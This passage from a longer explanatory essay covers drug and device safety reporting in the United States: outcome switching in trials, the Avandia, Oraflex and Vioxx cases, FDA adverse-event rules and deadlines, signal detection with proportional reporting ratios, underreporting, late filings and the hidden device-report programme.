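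Honest changes of measure and neglected paperwork would not favour good results 19 times out of 23, though either can explain an individual case. A test may prove unworkable, or the researchers may learn of a better one while they still don't know who got which treatment. A busy team may also forget to update its register entry.

Stricter journals did not solve the problem. Goldacre and colleagues (2019), in a project called COMPare, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks, starting in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed guidelines requiring authors to report every planned measure and explain any changes. The team compared each article with the plan written before the trial began, or with the register entry if they could not get the plan. In 58 of the 67 trials, the article left out planned measures or added new ones without saying so, and the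 discrepancies were serious enough that the team wrote to the journal. The average article contained more than five undeclared additions.

The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Some of the mismatches were minor, and several editors and authors disputed the team's method, arguing that a register entry is too brief to judge a complex trial against. But the journals' own guidelines called only for a sentence of explanation, which would have answered most of the complaints.

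COMPare and Mathieu's study include no earlier period for comparison, so they can't show whether outcome switching has become rarer. A switch that anyone can look up still does little harm to the company if journal editors ignore it and doctors read only the article.

### Rosiglitazone and the register that GSK had to open

The clearest case of outsiders using posted results to find a danger came from the register that GSK set up under its settlement with New York. The FDA approved GSK's diabetes drug rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, in 1999 on evidence that it lowers blood sugar. Doctors hoped it would also prevent heart attacks, which kill many people with diabetes.

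Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, found GSK's trials of rosiglitazone (Avandia) online. Most had never been published in a journal. With the statistician Kathy Wolski, he combined 42 trials with about 28,000 patients in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death from Cardiovascular Causes* (2007). Patients on rosiglitazone had 43% higher odds of a heart attack than those on a placebo or another drug. The estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 98%. Deaths from heart disease and stroke also appeared more common with rosiglitazone, but the difference could have been due to chance.

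Nissen and Wolski compared the patients within each trial and then combined the differences. Adding up the patients across trials would have been misleading. There were 86 heart attacks among about 15,600 patients on rosiglitazone and 72 among about 12,300 others, a slightly lower rate on the drug. But the trial with the most heart attacks had given rosiglitazone to only a third of its patients, which raised the total for the other drugs. No single trial had enough heart attacks to reveal the pattern, which is why access to the unpublished trials mattered so much.

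GSK already knew of the signal. Its own combined analysis, which it gave to the FDA in August 2006, had found about 31% more events caused by poor blood supply to the heart. Neither GSK nor the FDA told the public about the danger until Nissen and Wolski published in May 2007. The FDA then added a prominent warning, and sales fell sharply. Part of GSK's $3 billion settlement in 2012 concerned safety data on Avandia that it had failed to give the FDA.

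Researchers still disagree about whether the drug causes heart attacks. Most of the trials were short and were not designed to look for heart attacks, so nobody had checked the diagnoses in a uniform way. Nissen and Wolski also had to leave out trials in which no patient had a heart attack, because their method can't use them. Other statisticians used different methods to include these trials and found smaller increases that could have been due to chance. When Nissen and Wolski repeated the analysis with 56 trials in 2010, their estimate of the increase fell to 28%.

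GSK relied on a trial called RECORD, which followed 4,447 patients for more than five years specifically to study rosiglitazone's effects on the heart. It found 14% more heart attacks on the drug, but the true effect could have been anywhere from a 20% decrease to a 63% increase. Patients and doctors knew which drug each patient was taking, and an FDA reviewer complained that some cases had been mishandled. In September 2010 the FDA severely restricted rosiglitazone, and European regulators took it off the market. A team at Duke University then re-examined the RECORD cases and largely confirmed the original result, and in 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions.

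Wallach and colleagues (2020, *BMJ*) later obtained individual patient records from GSK. In the 33 trials with such records, rosiglitazone increased a combined measure of heart attack, heart failure and death by 33%, mainly because of heart failure, a known side effect. The increase in heart attacks was only 17% and could have been chance. The records also contained heart attacks that were missing from the summaries Nissen and Wolski had used. In 2007 those summaries had been enough for two outsiders to warn the public of a possible risk that GSK and the FDA had kept to themselves, but they weren't detailed enough to settle whether the warning was justified.

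## The duty to report harm seen in use

Even a company that posts every trial result can miss a rare harm. If a drug destroys the liver of one patient in 10,000, trials with 3,000 patients have only about a one in four chance of including even one case. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 of them will be harmed this way, but they will have different doctors, few of whom will see a second case. Some of those doctors will tell the manufacturer, which may be the first to notice a pattern. The duty to report adverse events requires the company to pass on these reports.

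### From thalidomide to Selacryn

Since 1962, American drug companies have had to report harm seen when their drugs are in use. Before then, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after filing with the FDA unless the agency objected, according to Clarke's *50 Years*, an FDA anniversary article. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve thalidomide because she thought the maker's safety data were incomplete. When birth defects in Europe proved her right, Congress took up a reform bill it had previously ignored.

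The *Drug Amendments of 1962* required companies to keep records of clinical experience with their approved drugs and to send the government the reports its regulations called for. The reports were meant to help the government decide whether to withdraw a drug's approval. Failing to report became an offence, and if a company failed repeatedly or deliberately, the government could withdraw the drug's approval for that reason alone.

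By the early 1980s, FDA regulations gave companies 15 working days to report an unexpected reaction. SmithKline missed that deadline with Selacryn, a blood-pressure drug that damaged some patients' livers. Multinational Monitor's *Smithkline Faces Suit Over Drug Side Effect* (1981) counted 12 liver cases that were reported late. In 1984 the government charged the company with 14 counts of failing to report reactions and 20 of false labelling, because the label said that Selacryn had no known causal link to liver damage. SmithKline pleaded guilty that December. The maximum fine was $34,000, according to Fiddaman (2007), a blogger who reprinted the *New York Times* story on the plea.

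### What Eli Lilly knew about Oraflex

Eli Lilly developed the arthritis drug benoxaprofen in Britain and began selling it there in 1980. In the United States, where the company called it Oraflex, about 3,000 people took it in trials. The FDA's outside advisers voted unanimously for approval in January 1982. They worried mainly that the drug made skin burn in sunlight and loosened fingernails, and they thought label warnings could deal with both. The FDA approved Oraflex on 19 April.

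By then, Lilly's British operation had been receiving reports of liver and kidney damage for more than a year. Pink Sheet's *Lilly Oraflex Adverse Reaction Reporting Was Limited to Cases Published* summarises the Justice Department's findings. Lilly learned of two deaths in Britain by February 1982 and three more on 7 April, 12 days before the approval. It did not tell the FDA about any of these deaths until 10 May, two days after the *British Medical Journal* published an article on all five.

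A British official then sent the FDA a list of 27 deaths, and the FDA's advisers met in June to discuss liver damage. By 23 June Lilly knew of about 50 unpublished liver and kidney reactions in Britain, but it discussed only published cases with the agency. On 22 July it gave the agency a one-page table of 17 others. Britain suspended the drug's licence on 4 August, after receiving more than 3,500 reports of harm, 61 of them deaths. Lilly announced the same day that it would stop distributing the drug worldwide.

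Oraflex was on the American market for 15 weeks. The Justice Department counted at least 26 patients who died of liver or kidney failure in that time. The FDA associated 49 American deaths with the drug, but this association does not prove that the drug caused each one.

The FDA had also overlooked evidence in its own files. The appendix to *Ilo Marie Grundberg, Janice Gray v. The Upjohn Company* (1990), a later lawsuit against another drug maker, reprints a House committee's report on its 1983 investigation. The FDA kept reports from trials in one file and the application for approval in another, and it did not routinely require its reviewers to read both. It therefore approved a label that omitted the liver reactions and wrongly stated that no one in the trials had developed kidney disease. More than five months after approving Oraflex, the agency could not say whether Lilly had told it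 about any foreign deaths before the approval, and it had never asked the countries where the drug was already on sale.

On 21 August 1985, Lilly pleaded guilty to 25 misdemeanours. Fifteen were for shipments with inadequate warnings and ten for late reports of liver or liver and kidney reactions. The judge fined the company the maximum of $25,000 and its former medical chief, Ian Shedden, $15,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Eli Lilly Pleads Guilty of Failure to Disclose Oraflex-Linked Deaths* (1985). Two years earlier, the jury in a civil suit had awarded $6 million, 240 times the company's fine, over the death of an 81-year-old woman. Lilly later settled that case on secret terms.

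No one has proved that Lilly hid the reports on purpose. The FDA had asked the Justice Department to find out whether the company was "intentionally scheming to conceal important information", but prosecutors did not allege intent, and the judge called the violations "totally and completely inadvertent". Pink Sheet reported Lilly's defence that it had told the FDA before approval about six kidney or liver and kidney cases from its trials, and that the agency had not thought them noteworthy. This reasonably answers the charge about the label. It does less to explain the late reports, because Lilly did more than miss a deadline when it told the FDA about the published cases but left out about 50 others.

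Fines have since grown. According to the Department of Justice, GSK's 2012 settlement included a $242.6 million criminal fine for leaving Avandia data out of required reports, even though the company had given the FDA the data in other forms.

### The 1985 rule

The FDA had published a new reporting rule in February, before Lilly's plea, and it took effect the day after the plea. In *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations*, the FDA explained that it wanted companies to draw attention to the reports most likely to reveal a new and serious danger. It was receiving almost 40,000 reports a year and had few staff to read them.

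The new rule loosened one requirement by making companies report unexpected reactions within 15 working days only if they were also serious. Previously, companies had to report all unexpected reactions by that deadline. The rule was stricter in other ways. Companies had to send quarterly reports for the first three years after approval, instead of just the first, and investigate urgent cases promptly. Until the FDA dropped the requirement in 1997, they also had to tell the agency within 15 working days if they found that a serious reaction already on the label had become significantly more frequent.

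Some commenters on the draft wanted companies to report deaths within 24 hours. The FDA refused because it expected such reports to be incomplete and to "clog up the system with useless information."

Congress extended companies' duties again after 2004, the year New York sued GSK over paroxetine and the FDA moved to ban the stimulant ephedra. A 2006 law extended adverse event reporting to dietary supplements and to the over-the-counter drugs that the earlier rule had not covered. FDAAA then required companies to post trial results.

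### From a phone call to a database

The current rule for approved drugs is *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, in the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers information from any source in the US or abroad, including doctors, patients, journal articles and unpublished papers. Overdoses, withdrawal symptoms and a drug's failure to work count as adverse events.

Suppose a company sells a new arthritis pill whose label warns of hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver. On 1 June a doctor phones to say that a patient taking the pill has died of liver failure. The company must first decide whether the event is serious. An event is serious if it kills the patient, puts their life in immediate danger, leads to a hospital stay, causes lasting disability or a birth defect, or needs treatment to prevent one of these outcomes.

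The company then checks the label. An event is "unexpected" if the label doesn't mention it, or mentions only something milder or less specific. Liver failure is worse than hepatitis, so this death is unexpected. The company must report it as soon as possible and no later than 16 June, 15 calendar days after the call. It must then investigate, and send any new information within 15 days of receiving it.

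| What the doctor reports | Serious? | Unexpected? | When the company must tell the FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild rash, not on the label | No | Yes | In the next periodic report |
| Hospital stay for hepatitis | Yes | No | In the next periodic report |
| Death from liver failure | Yes | Yes | Within 15 days |
| Hospital stay for a hip broken in a fall | Yes | Yes | Within 15 days |

The company sends periodic reports every quarter for three years after approval and once a year after that, so a harm already on the label still reaches the FDA, but later. Under TSCA, Elementis could withhold a whole study because it concerned a known harm. The drug rule also leaves less to the company's judgement than TSCA's "substantial risk" does, since anyone can check a death against the label. The main exception is events in studies the company runs after approval, which it must report within 15 days only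 if it concludes that the drug may well have caused them.

Each report gives the patient's age, sex and weight, the dose, any other medicines, and whether the problem eased when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when the patient resumed it. A code replaces the patient's name. Companies file electronically, and the reports go into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), according to the FDA's *Postmarketing Adverse Event Reporting Compliance Program*. Anyone can search a public version of the database. Doctors and patients can also report to the FDA directly.

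### How analysts find a signal

A pattern of reports that deserves investigation is called a signal. Analysts can check whether a particular event makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. They can't use the database to work out how often the drug causes harm, because it doesn't show how many people took the drug safely or how many harms went unreported.

One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio. In this invented example, the database holds 100,000 reports, of which 400 concern the arthritis pill.

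| | Liver failure | Any other event | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis pill | 20 (*a*) | 380 (*b*) | 400 |
| All other drugs | 996 (*c*) | 98,604 (*d*) | 99,600 |

The ratio is the share of the pill's reports that mention liver failure, divided by the same share for all other drugs:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = (20 / 400) ÷ (996 / 99,600) = 5% ÷ 1% = 5

If the pill's reports resembled those for other drugs, about four of the 400 would mention liver failure. The database has 20, a ratio of about 5 to the expected number. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 3.2 to 7.7. A common rule of thumb treats a drug and event as a signal if there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and a standard statistical test suggests that the excess is not due to chance. Some analysts use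 more complex methods that reduce the ratio when it is based on only a few reports.

Underreporting doesn't change the ratio as long as people miss the same share of every kind of event. If doctors reported half as many events of every kind, all four numbers in the table would halve and the ratio would still be 5. But a ratio of 5 does not mean that the pill makes liver failure five times as likely. If a news story about rashes prompted 1,600 more people to report a rash from the pill, liver failure would account for 20 of 2,000 reports, or 1%, and the ratio would fall to 1 even though the pill was no safer.

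A signal therefore starts an inquiry. Analysts read the 20 reports to see whether the patients fell ill soon after starting the pill and whether they had other diseases or were taking other drugs. The FDA may then ask for a study, change the label, warn doctors or, in rare cases, seek the drug's removal from the market.

### Why a company must report harms it does not blame on its drug

A drug company must report a patient's death even if it is convinced that its pill was not the cause, perhaps because the patient drank heavily and took four other medicines. It must do so because a single case rarely shows what caused the death. Only a comparison with many other cases can show that, and the comparison fails if companies leave out the doubtful cases.

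Suppose the company investigated all 20 liver failures, found another plausible cause for 16, and reported only the other four. Liver failure would make up four of its 384 reports, and the ratio would be 1.04. The signal would disappear even if the company had judged each case honestly. Lilly's chairman defended his company in 1985 by saying that nothing it received from foreign sales before approval had "supported a different scientific conclusion" about liver and kidney reactions, but the company's duty was to send in the reports whatever it concluded from them.

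A company that reports deaths it doesn't think it caused will worry that patients' lawyers will use the reports in court. By mid-1981, SmithKline was facing more than 50 lawsuits over Selacryn. The drug rule therefore states that a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm, and that the company may deny that it did. The Code of Federal Regulations gives device makers the same protection. In its 1991 audit, the EPA similarly stopped asking companies to admit that each late study was a violation.

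Despite this protection, patients can still sue and use other evidence to show that the drug harmed them. Companies also still have a commercial reason to keep quiet, because enough reports may lead the FDA to add a warning or withdraw the drug.

### Trials, devices and supplements

The rules for other products differ mainly in how strongly the company must suspect its product before it has to report.

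| Product | What the company must report quickly | Must it suspect its product? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved drug | Serious event that is not on the label | No | 15 calendar days |
| Drug in a trial | Serious, unexpected event that the drug may have caused | Yes | 15 calendar days, or 7 if fatal or life-threatening |
| Medical device | Death or serious injury that the device may have caused, or a malfunction that could cause one | Yes | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if urgent |
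| Supplement or older over-the-counter drug | Any serious event reported to the company | No | 15 working days |

*IND safety reporting*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a company to report a serious event during a trial only if some evidence suggests that the drug caused it. One case is enough if the event is uncommon and drugs are a well-known cause, as with severe liver injury. But if a trial enrols elderly people with heart disease, some will have heart attacks whatever they take. The company then has to compare the patients on the drug with a control group, and report if heart attacks are more common in the drug group. This is a sensible use of the control group, which doctors' scattered reports lack. But it gives the company more discretion, and the 15-day deadline starts only when the company decides that the evidence qualifies. For deaths and life-threatening events,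 the seven-day deadline starts when the company first receives the information.

Under the trial rule, companies must report harm to patients and, as under section 8(e), animal and laboratory results that suggest a significant risk to people. They must also review reports from countries where the drug is already on sale, the source of Lilly's unreported cases. They must warn the FDA and every doctor running a trial of the drug.

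Device makers must report some near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose the alarm on a hospital drug pump fails to sound when the bag runs dry, but a nurse notices in time. The Code of Federal Regulations' *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires the manufacturer to report the failure if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury.

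In *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), the FDA tells companies to presume that any malfunction will recur, and to report it if the chance of serious harm would then be more than remote. This applies even if a technician can fix the fault during routine maintenance. Once a malfunction has killed or seriously injured someone, the company must report every further instance, normally until two years have passed without another death or serious injury. The FDA generally considers a company aware of an event as soon as any employee is, including salespeople and repair staff.

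The drug rule has no equivalent. Under it, an event does not count as "life-threatening" if it would have been dangerous only in a more severe form. The difference makes sense, because an engineer can often work out what a broken alarm would do next time, whereas a mild rash is little help in predicting whether the next patient will have a fatal one. But the device rule relies more on the company's opinion. The company need not report if a qualified person, such as a doctor, nurse or biomedical engineer, reasonably concludes that the device did not cause the injury or that the malfunction would be unlikely to cause one. It also need not report a user's mistake that caused no death or serious injury and involved no fault in the device.

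Manufacturers of dietary supplements had no duty to report harm until Congress passed the *Dietary Supplement and Nonprescription Drug Consumer Protection Act* (2006). According to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (2006), the FDA relied partly on adverse event reports when it moved to ban ephedra supplements in February 2004, and it had not previously been able to see a significant number of them. The committee's report on the bill also describes a gap in the rules for over-the-counter drugs. Companies had to report harm from drugs that had once needed a prescription, but not from older remedies that they could sell without individual approval, although many reported it voluntarily.

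The 2006 law requires the label to carry an American address or phone number where people can report serious harm. The company must forward each serious report within 15 working days, with a copy of the label, even if the label already warns of the harm. The committee said this duty applies even if the customer never saw a doctor and has no proof. The company must also keep records of all reports, serious or not, for six years. To discourage hoaxes, Congress made it an offence to falsify a report of a serious event to the company or the government.

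## What adverse event reports catch and what they miss

Adverse event reports from doctors and patients contributed to 52% of the safety-related label changes that the FDA and drug companies made to 371 drugs in 2010. Lester, Neyarapally and colleagues (2013) reviewed the FDA's internal files on these drugs in *Evaluation of FDA safety‐related drug label changes in 2010*. Clinical trials, the next most common source, contributed to 16% of the changes, according to *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa*, which summarises the same study.

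A report that contributed to a change did not necessarily start it. For the new drugs the FDA approved in 2008, reports in its database triggered 69% of the safety changes in the first year on the market but only 15% over ten years. In later years, the leading source was the companies' own safety databases, which also hold reports from doctors and patients. New safety problems can still appear in old drugs. Half of the drugs Lester and colleagues studied had been on the market for 11 years or more.

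The FDA acts on most of the safety signals it publishes. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) counted 603 signals between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413, and 322 of those (78%) had led to action, nearly always a change to the label. It is less clear how often the FDA was right. The paper found relevant published studies for 57 resolved signals from 2014 and 2015, and these supported the FDA's action in only 17 cases. Most of the studies were reports of individual patients, so the lack of support may only mean that nobody had done a more rigorous study.

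### A drug that the reports brought down

Adverse event reporting clearly succeeded with cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that Bayer sold as Baycol. All statins occasionally cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can destroy the kidneys. By the summer of 2001, the FDA had reports that 31 Americans taking cerivastatin had died of the condition. Surveillance also found 385 non-fatal cases among an estimated 700,000 American users. The risk was five to ten times that of other statins, and higher still for patients who took the full dose or also took gemfibrozil, another cholesterol medicine. Bayer withdrew cerivastatin from the American market that August without waiting for a controlled trial.

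The campaign group Public Citizen then asked the FDA to put its strongest warning about rhabdomyolysis on statin labels. The agency refused, saying it couldn't determine from its database how often a drug causes harm, according to Pink Sheet's *AERS Database Cannot Determine Adverse Event Incidence, FDA Says*. The FDA called cerivastatin and high-dose simvastatin outliers. This distinction was reasonable, because uneven reporting could hardly have produced a gap as large as cerivastatin's but could easily explain small differences among the other statins.

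Adverse event reports can also raise false alarms. In 2008 and 2009, the FDA required patient guides for two quit-smoking drugs, Chantix and Zyban, because of concerns about psychiatric side effects. It also used powers gained under the 2007 law to order a controlled trial (Racoosin 2025). The trial enrolled about 8,000 smokers and found no significant increase in serious psychiatric effects. In 2016 the FDA removed its strongest warning from both labels. In the meantime, some smokers had probably avoided the drugs and kept smoking, a harm that doctors would not think to report as an adverse event.

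### Most harms go unreported

A company can forward only the reports it receives, and most harms are never reported to it. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), by Hazell and Shakir, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In each, researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. Family doctors failed to report 95% of all reactions and 80% of serious ones. In hospitals, the median for serious reactions was still 95%.

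More recent work suggests that the share of harms that get reported varies widely. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017) compared the number of reports in the FDA's database with the number of harms expected from each drug's known risks and estimated use. For statins, between 0.01% and 44% of the expected events had been reported, depending on the event. For some other drugs the figure exceeded 100%, so the estimates are rough. Even so, variation this large is a problem for the proportional reporting ratio, which is reliable only if people fail to report about the same share of every kind of event.

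A legal duty to report does not end underreporting. Swiss law requires health professionals to report serious reactions, yet four hospitals with about 55,000 inpatient stays a year were sending the regulator an average of 18 reports a year. Weber, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, used diagnosis codes to find likely cases from the second half of 2023. They reviewed 814 admissions, stopping once they had confirmed that a drug had caused 200 of them. They estimated that the four hospitals had about 500 such admissions a year, so staff had been reporting fewer than 4% of them. Collecting and sending the details of a confirmed case took eight minutes. Many of the cases were overdoses of familiar drugs such as sedatives and opioids, so reporting them might not have taught the regulator much.

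Doctors in the United States don't have to report drug reactions. Many problems with medical devices also go unreported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health workers and found that 45% had come across an adverse event involving a device, but only 17% had ever reported one.

Under-reporting matters less when the harm is rare and doctors readily suspect a drug. Suppose a million people take a drug that destroys the liver of one user in 10,000. If doctors report only 6% of the 100 cases, the FDA still gets six reports, twice the rule-of-thumb minimum for a signal. Reports also catch toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which the skin peels off in sheets. As many as 96% of cases may go unreported, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, yet individual case reports are the main evidence behind the label warnings about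 it. FDA staff argue that a few well-documented cases can justify action when an event is this rare.

### Reports that arrive late

Companies forward reports much more reliably than doctors make them, but they often miss the deadline. *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined a decade of reports that companies had to send to the FDA within 15 days, and counted the days between the company's receipt of the information and the FDA's. Of more than 1.6 million reports, 160,383 (9.94%) were late, and 40,464 of those involved a patient who had died, according to Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (2015).

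Reports of deaths were more likely to be late than other reports. Ma and colleagues suggested that companies may spend longer verifying them, but pointed out that the rule doesn't allow extra time for this.

Medical device makers normally have 30 days to report an adverse event after learning of it. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, studied 4.4 million reports that manufacturers sent to MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device problems, between September 2019 and December 2022. About 71% arrived on time, 4.5% were up to five months late, and 9.1% came more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. The remaining 15% had missing or impossible dates. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* said that over 1.2 million reports had missed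 the deadline, but more than half of these had missing or impossible dates, and some of those may have been on time. About 600,000 were definitely late.

| Type of event | Reports | Definitely late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 13% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14% |

Unlike drug companies, device makers reported deaths faster than less serious events. But they were late more often with the highest-risk devices (22.4% of reports with usable dates) than with the lowest-risk ones (6.9%). Three manufacturers and 13 devices, out of more than 3,000 manufacturers and 88,000 devices, accounted for over half of the late reports. A regulator with few staff could therefore fix much of the problem by pursuing three companies.

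Both studies probably understate the failure, because they rely on dates that the companies supplied and can't include reports that were never sent. Some reports are also misclassified. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR)* cites an analysis that found manufacturers and others had filed nearly a quarter of the device-related deaths in MAUDE as injuries, malfunctions or "other".

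### Too many reports

The FDA had trouble reading 40,000 drug reports a year in the 1980s. It received 780,000 in 2011 and more than 2.3 million in 2021, according to Fronteras Desk's *Study raises concerns about FDA evidence and transparency*. The 2007 law required the agency to screen its database every two weeks and publish a list of new signals each quarter. Congress dropped the screening requirement in 2016 but kept the quarterly list. In March 2026 the FDA moved the drug reports from FAERS to a new system, AEMS, which is meant to combine its separate databases for drugs, devices, food and other products (FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*).

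A large volume of reports is less of a problem for approved drugs, because a computer can search the reports for unusual ratios. Reports from clinical trials are harder to handle, since someone has to judge each urgent case. The FDA's cancer drug office received an average of 17,686 urgent trial reports a year between 2006 and 2014. Jarow and colleagues at the agency checked a random sample of 160 from 2015 and found that only 22 were informative. If that share was typical, staff had to read about 15,000 uninformative reports a year to find about 2,400 informative ones.

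The FDA had already tried to reduce the number of urgent reports. In 2010 it published a rule that told companies not to send urgent reports of individual cases if they had little reason to think the drug was responsible, and it added guidance in 2012, according to CTTI's *Safety Reporting Meeting Summary* (2021). But the number of urgent reports per drug under study rose slightly after the FDA published the rule.

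The incentives help explain why. Prosecutors charged SmithKline and Eli Lilly over late reports, but a company that sends a useless report on time has little to fear. A cautious safety officer will therefore send anything doubtful, as companies did in the EPA's audit. This burdens the FDA and the doctors running the trials, who receive the same warnings and may stop reading them carefully. In 2017 an FDA official, Dr Chuk, called for companies to use consistent standards when deciding whether a drug had caused an adverse event, and said the agency planned to receive trial reports in a digital format that would make useless ones easier to spot (Oncology Practice Management's *FDA perspective on safety reporting of serious adverse events*).

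### The device reports that the public couldn't see

For nearly 20 years, the FDA dealt with the volume of device reports partly by letting manufacturers file them out of public view. In the late 1990s, about 15 employees were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many of them almost identical. Larry Kessler, then an FDA official, called the work "mind-numbing" and proposed that makers of devices with well-understood problems send a spreadsheet every few months instead of individual reports. Staff could then look for new problems or sudden increases. The FDA called this "alternative summary reporting".

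The idea was sensible, and the FDA at first published the list of exempt devices but later stopped. The programme eventually covered about 100 devices, including breathing machines and heart pumps. Companies still had to report deaths to MAUDE, but their reports of injuries and malfunctions went into an internal database. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* revealed in March 2019 that companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. Robert Califf, who ran the agency from 2016 to 2017, said he had never heard of the programme.

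Surgical staplers show how this affected the public record. These devices cut and seal tissue during operations, and a patient can bleed to death if one fails on a major blood vessel. After a stapler jammed during an appendix operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds said they had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000.

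An exemption could also make a dangerous product look better than its competitors. Christine Posin, a consultant to device companies, told KFF Health News that sales representatives could show doctors a printout of only the public reports. When the exemption ended for one company's surgical staples, its public reports of malfunctions and injuries rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018. To someone watching MAUDE, the staples would have seemed suddenly dangerous.

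The FDA created other, equally obscure exemptions. Makers of pelvic mesh could file a single injury report and attach a spreadsheet of injuries alleged in lawsuits. One such spreadsheet listed 1,175 injuries. In 2013 Marty Makary, who later became head of the FDA, complained that the maker of a surgical robot was filing suspiciously few reports. Within months the agency let the company cover about 1,400 alleged injuries in one report. Another exemption let companies summarise deaths recorded in medical societies' patient registers, and the maker of one heart valve reported more than 1,800 deaths this way from 2016. The company said this prevented duplicate reports.

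In June 2019 the FDA formally ended alternative summary reporting and released the old reports, which went back to 1999. KFF Health News counted 5.7 million of them, while ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* put the total at more than 6 million. Nearly half a million concerned breast implants, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database*. A newer programme still allows summary reports for many devices, but companies must file them publicly.

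The FDA had maintained that the exemptions let it review events more efficiently without losing information. But it began a review of stapler safety only after the KFF Health News story, and in 2021 it reclassified staplers to supervise them more closely. By then, manufacturers had been sending it stapler spreadsheets for about two decades, with more than 5,100 reports in the first 28 months.

### Vioxx and the trouble with common illnesses

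Some harms would escape a reporting system even if every company obeyed the rules. Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999, mainly to people with arthritis. Many were elderly, and heart attacks are common at that age. A doctor whose 70-year-old patient has one will usually blame age, smoking or blood pressure rather than a painkiller.

The danger became clear in a controlled trial, APPROVe, which Merck had set up to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. The trial randomly assigned 2,586 patients to rofecoxib or placebo. Of those on the drug, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or other event caused by a blood clot, compared with 26 on placebo. The yearly rates per 100 patients were 1.50 events on rofecoxib and 0.78 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide in September 2004, and Bresalier and colleagues published the heart results in the *New England Journal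 of Medicine* in 2005.

The same numbers show why individual reports could not have settled the question. Suppose a million people like those in the trial take a painkiller for a year. In the table, one painkiller is harmless and the other is as risky as rofecoxib, but doctors report twice the share of events for the harmless one.

| | Harmless painkiller | Painkiller as risky as rofecoxib |
|---|---|---|
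| Heart attacks, strokes and other clots | 7,800 | 15,000 |
| Share that doctors report | 6% | 3% |
| Reports the FDA receives | 468 | 450 |

The dangerous drug harms an extra 7,200 people but produces fewer reports. Both reporting rates are well within the range that Hazell and Shakir found. Reading individual reports wouldn't help, because a heart attack caused by the drug looks like any other. The proportional reporting ratio might be high, but a sceptic could attribute that to the patients' age. Cerivastatin was different because rhabdomyolysis rarely occurs without a cause that a doctor can look for.

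Merck and the FDA had earlier evidence from another trial. VIGOR, published in 2000, compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Heart attacks occurred in 0.4% of those on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, and the trial couldn't disprove this because it had no placebo group. The FDA added the findings to the label in 2002, and the drug stayed on sale for another two years. Other safeguards therefore failed along with adverse event reports, which could not help settle whether naproxen had protected the heart.

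### Counting the people who take a drug

A reporting database doesn't show how many people a drug harmed or how many took it, so a rise in reports is hard to interpret. If reports of heart attacks double in a year, the drug may have become more dangerous, or twice as many people may be taking it.

Sales figures make it possible to calculate a reporting rate, but they don't show how many problems went unreported. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer* looked at a gel that doctors inject to protect the rectum during radiotherapy for prostate cancer. The MAUDE database held 1,005 American reports about the gel, and the manufacturer had sold 251,836 units in the country, so the reporting rate was 0.40%. If only one problem in ten led to a report, the true rate of problems would be about 4%.

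Medical records can supply both numbers. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues used records from Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer that also runs hospitals, to study about 1.4 million people who had taken rofecoxib or other painkillers of the same general type. The odds of serious heart disease were 59% higher for people on rofecoxib than for those on celecoxib, a close competitor, though the estimate was imprecise. The study could include heart attacks that no doctor had blamed on a painkiller, but it appeared in 2005, after Merck had withdrawn rofecoxib.

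A 2007 law required the FDA to build a system for routinely checking patients' records for harm from drugs, with access to data on at least 100 million people by 2012. The system, Sentinel, uses insurance claims and electronic health records. Insurers and health systems keep their own data and run the analyses that the FDA sends them. A typical analysis identifies everyone who started a drug and counts those later hospitalized with a particular illness, whether or not anyone suspected the drug. It then compares the rate with that of similar patients on another medicine.

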